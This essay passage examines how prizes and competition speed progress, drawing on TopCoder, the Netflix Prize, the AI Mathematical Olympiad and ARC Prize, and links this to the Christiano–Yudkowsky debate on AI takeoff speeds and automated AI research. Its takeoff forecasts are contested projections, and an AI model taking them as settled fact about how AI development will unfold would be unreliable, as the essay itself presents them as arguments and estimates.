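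Prizes can also fail to attract the best work. *Prestige and Profit* examines several thousand awards that the Royal Society of Arts offered between 1750 and 1850. Inventors with a commercially valuable idea usually patented it and ignored the prizes, which the society at first refused to give for patented inventions. MindsAI made a similar choice in 2024 when it kept its code private.

### What happens when more people compete

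*Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) studied how people perform once they have entered a contest. It used records from TopCoder, a website where programmers had 75 minutes to solve three problems. The site divided entrants into groups of up to 20, gave the groups the same problems, and ranked people within each group. Some people signed up but never showed up, so the groups differed in size for reasons unrelated to the problems. The study covers 645 problems and 9,661 cases of a group working on a problem.

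Each extra competitor lowered a group's average score by about five points, from a typical average of 283, probably because people try less hard when they have less chance of winning. The best score in the group fell less than the others, and on the most uncertain problems it rose as the group grew.

Boudreau and colleagues measured uncertainty by counting the fields of knowledge a problem drew on. In one routine problem, contestants had to work out how far a stack of overlapping playing cards could reach over the edge of a table, and 82% of the 264 answers were correct. A harder one, about passing and shooting in basketball, combined geometry, graph theory and other mathematics. Of the 338 people who opened it, only 47 produced a working program.

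Extra people help with the second kind of problem because any of them might find an approach that the others miss. If each competitor independently has a chance *p* of finding it, the chance that at least one of *n* competitors does so is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each person has a 1% chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one succeeds is 14% in a group of 15 and 18% in a group of 20. On a routine problem, most competitors already know the approach, so another person adds little besides more competition.

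ARC in 2024 was clearly an uncertain problem, and an open contest suited it. But the gain from each extra entrant shrinks as a contest grows. Suppose teams' scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the best of 300 teams, about the number in the 2023 ARCathon, would score 29 points above the mean, compared with 32 for the best of 913 teams and 33 for the best of 1,430.

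On these assumptions, the growth in the number of teams from 2023 to 2024 would have added about five points to the top score, and the growth from 2020 to 2024 only one. The record rose by 21 points during the 2024 contest. Real scores don't follow a bell curve exactly, and publicity may have brought in better teams as well as more of them. Still, the number of teams probably explains only a small part of the rise.

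The loss of effort may also be smaller among the strongest competitors. *Incentives in Contests with Heterogeneous Solvers* (2017) corrects an earlier theory that everyone puts in less effort as a contest grows, showing that experts may work harder instead, because they expect a better rival. MindsAI kept improving in a much larger field than the year before, which is at least consistent with this.

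We can't get a figure for ARC from the TopCoder results. Almost all the TopCoder groups had 15 to 20 people, who worked for little more than an hour. ARC contestants had five months and could copy one another's published code, so an extra team could help its rivals while competing with them.

### Netflix and the mathematical olympiad

Two other AI contests show how progress can look from year to year. In October 2006 Netflix, which then rented DVDs by post, offered $1 million for a program that could predict its customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own. According to Boudreau and colleagues, 5,169 individuals and teams submitted entries. Netflix measured the error as

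√(average of (predicted rating − actual rating)²)

so a few large mistakes cost more than many small ones.

| Date | Best reduction in error | Gain since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| October 2006 | 0% | – |
| October 2007 | 8.43% | 8.43 points |
| October 2008 | 9.44% | 1.01 points |
| July 2009 | 10.06% | 0.62 points |

The contestants made 84% of the total gain in the first year. They then spent almost two more years on the remaining 16%, much of which came from combining the predictions of hundreds of models. The winning team formed when three earlier teams merged.

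The first-year gain in the Netflix contest is roughly what we would expect when many people start work on a neglected problem with tools that are already good enough. One of the most successful methods ran on ordinary computers. It described each customer and each film by a short list of numbers and predicted a rating from how well the two lists matched. But Netflix had also released about 100 million ratings, which outside researchers had never had. The gain therefore came from new data as well as new effort, and we can't separate their effects using this contest.

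ARC scores followed a different path in 2024, rising slightly faster in the second half of the contest than in the first. One reason may be that people don't always give the same film the same rating, which limits how accurate any prediction can be, while ARC puzzles have exact answers, so a better method could keep solving more of them. ARC contestants may also have benefited from the better models they received during the summer.

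The AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize, funded by the trading firm XTX Markets, is closer to ARC in this respect. It is for openly published AI systems that can solve olympiad problems, and like ARC Prize it has run contests on Kaggle. In June 2024 the team Numina won its first progress prize by solving 29 of 50 hidden problems with a version of DeepSeekMath, an open model with seven billion parameters.

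The second round opened in October 2024 with harder problems. In January 2025, about halfway through, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open reasoning model. A team from Nvidia won by solving 34 of 50 problems, using a model it had trained partly on solutions that R1 had generated.

The contestants did a lot of work to make their models accurate and fast enough, but they could not have used R1's solutions before R1 existed. The two scores don't show how much their work and R1's solutions each contributed. The problems had also become harder, and a difference of five out of 50 could easily be due to chance. Running Numina's program on the second set of problems, and then replacing only its model, would separate the two factors much better. The same test would help with ARC.

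### Neglected problems and sudden jumps

How fast effort can close a gap matters in a long-running argument about advanced AI. Some researchers expect a "fast takeoff", in which AI goes from modestly affecting the world to transforming it almost at once. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argued that a slower change was more likely, with the world economy doubling over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. His main reason was that somebody would build a slightly worse version of any very powerful AI first, and that version would already have large effects.

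Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) is an online debate between Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who expects much more sudden change than Christiano does. Christiano said that it is easier to improve things on which people have spent little money. He used this to explain AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a leading Go player in 2016. Until then, a single programmer could build one of the strongest Go programs, but DeepMind used a large team. Even so, he thought AlphaGo's jump equaled only a few years of ordinary progress. He expected companies to spend so much on advanced AI that nobody could gain such an easy lead.

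Yudkowsky replied that a well-funded industry can still neglect some approaches. A company might put a billion dollars into an unusual kind of AI before anyone else had spent a tenth as much on it. He also argued that small technical changes can have very large effects. A nuclear reaction dies out if each neutron produces 0.999 new ones on average, but keeps growing if each produces 1.001. Humans achieved far more than chimpanzees, although evolution had changed their brains relatively little.

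ARC gives some support to both views. Companies were spending billions on language models while a handful of people worked on test-time training for ARC, so a crowded field did contain a neglected area. But Christiano had also argued that a technique useful for general problem-solving would probably help with much of what people already did with machine learning, and so would not stay neglected. OpenAI's reasoning models fit this argument well, since the company built them for general use.

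### How common are jumps?

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, has looked for sudden jumps in the history of technology, measuring each by how many years of progress at the previous rate it brought at once. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports on 37 trends. Ten events clearly brought more than 100 years of progress, and five more brought between 10 and 100. Another 48 events seemed to bring at least ten years, but the earlier trends were too unclear for Grace to be confident.

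Several cases fit Christiano's idea. The Manhattan Project spent about $23 billion in 2018 dollars on the first nuclear weapons, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before. Germany's Paris Gun, used in the First World War, fired shells 25 miles into the air, when the previous record was about one mile. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been possible for some time but not worth building, because it was too inaccurate for most military purposes.

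Other jumps had different causes. The nuclear bomb also relied on newly discovered physics. From 1911, physicists gradually raised the highest temperature at which a material was known to conduct electricity without resistance, but the record jumped when they found a new family of materials in the 1980s.

The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, won a large prize from the *Daily Mail*. Several teams had prepared to compete for it as soon as the war ended. The winners crossed about four times as fast as the best passenger ships. Aircraft had been getting faster for 16 years, but the speed record for crossing the Atlantic jumped only when they could fly far enough to make the trip. The prize may have decided who flew first and in what year, but it could not have produced the same flight in 1909.

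These cases don't directly test whether neglected fields have more jumps, because AI Impacts measured the size of each jump but not how many people had been working beforehand. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* found jumps of at least ten years in 20 of 38 trends, but the sample was also unusual because the group mostly looked at technologies that somebody had already suggested as candidates for such jumps, as *A prior for technological discontinuities* points out. That essay found big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies and estimated that about four would count as large and clear under AI Impacts' stricter rules. AI Impacts also concludes that large jumps appear to be rare.

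By the same measure, ARC-AGI-1 just misses the ten-year threshold. Scores rose 3.8 points a year in the slow years. At that pace, the more expensive o3 preview run's 34-point lead over the previous best equals about nine years of progress, and the whole rise during the 2024 contest equals less than six. But scores can't go above 100%, which limits how large any jump can be. Even a rise from 0% to 100% in a day would count as only 26 years of progress.

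### Problems that take longer to test

ARC is probably close to an ideal subject for a prize. Entries were cheap to run, and a computer could score them exactly within a day. People had also shown that the puzzles could be solved, whereas nobody could have known whether a cheap substitute for guano was possible.

The agricultural society's inventors learned much more slowly than ARC teams, because they could try a new design in a real harvest about once a year, while an ARC team could submit new entries every day. In 1877 the society's judges tested machines for binding sheaves of corn and withheld the gold medal because none worked well enough. The American manufacturer Cyrus McCormick won it the next year with an improved machine. The trials were also expensive, at about £2,000 a year by 1878.

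The first working telegraph cable across the Atlantic failed within weeks in 1858, and Grace reports that the second took another eight years, mostly for lack of support. Each attempt required ships and more than a thousand miles of cable, so thousands of enthusiasts could not have tried their own. In medicine, Yudkowsky argued, researchers could already design a vaccine in a day, and regulation took up most of the remaining time. Doubling the number of designers would hardly bring such a vaccine to patients sooner.

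ARC may also be an unrepresentative example, chosen because it turned out well. People remember a benchmark whose scores stayed flat for years and then rose quickly after a prize, and pay less attention to prizes that nobody won. A fair estimate of how much neglect slows progress would need a list of neglected problems made before the prizes were offered.

### If effort becomes cheap

Attracting people to ARC took a large prize and a publicity campaign, and few of those who came became serious competitors. If AI systems could do research, a company could copy one that already knew the field and set many copies to work on a neglected problem, without persuading anyone to change careers. In his 2021 debate with Yudkowsky, Christiano thought that Codex, OpenAI's early programming model, was not yet useful. By 2026, Claude models were helping Case and Danger with their ARC entry.

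Extra researchers still hinder one another. According to a comment on *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, twice as many people can't do the same work twice as fast. In a simple model, the speed of progress is proportional to *N*^λ, where *N* is the number of researchers and λ is less than 1. If λ is 0.5, ten times as many researchers make progress only 3.2 times as fast. λ might be even lower for copies of one AI system than for people, since the copies may all think of the same ideas. Boudreau and colleagues' results suggest that extra competitors help most when they try different approaches.

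Even a gradual change could then be quick. Christiano described AI doubling the speed of AI research, doubling it again six months later and again three months after that. If the first doubling took a year and each later one took half as long as the one before, all of them would fit within two years (12 + 6 + 3 + … = 24 months). In practice some other limit, such as the supply of computers, would slow the process first. In researcher Tom Davidson's model, described in Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Christiano himself puts the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

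Cheap automated effort would probably speed up progress most on problems like ARC, where a computer can score thousands of attempts without human help. Scores on many neglected benchmarks could then rise quickly and sharply, while work that depends on harvests, clinical trials or new factories might speed up much less.
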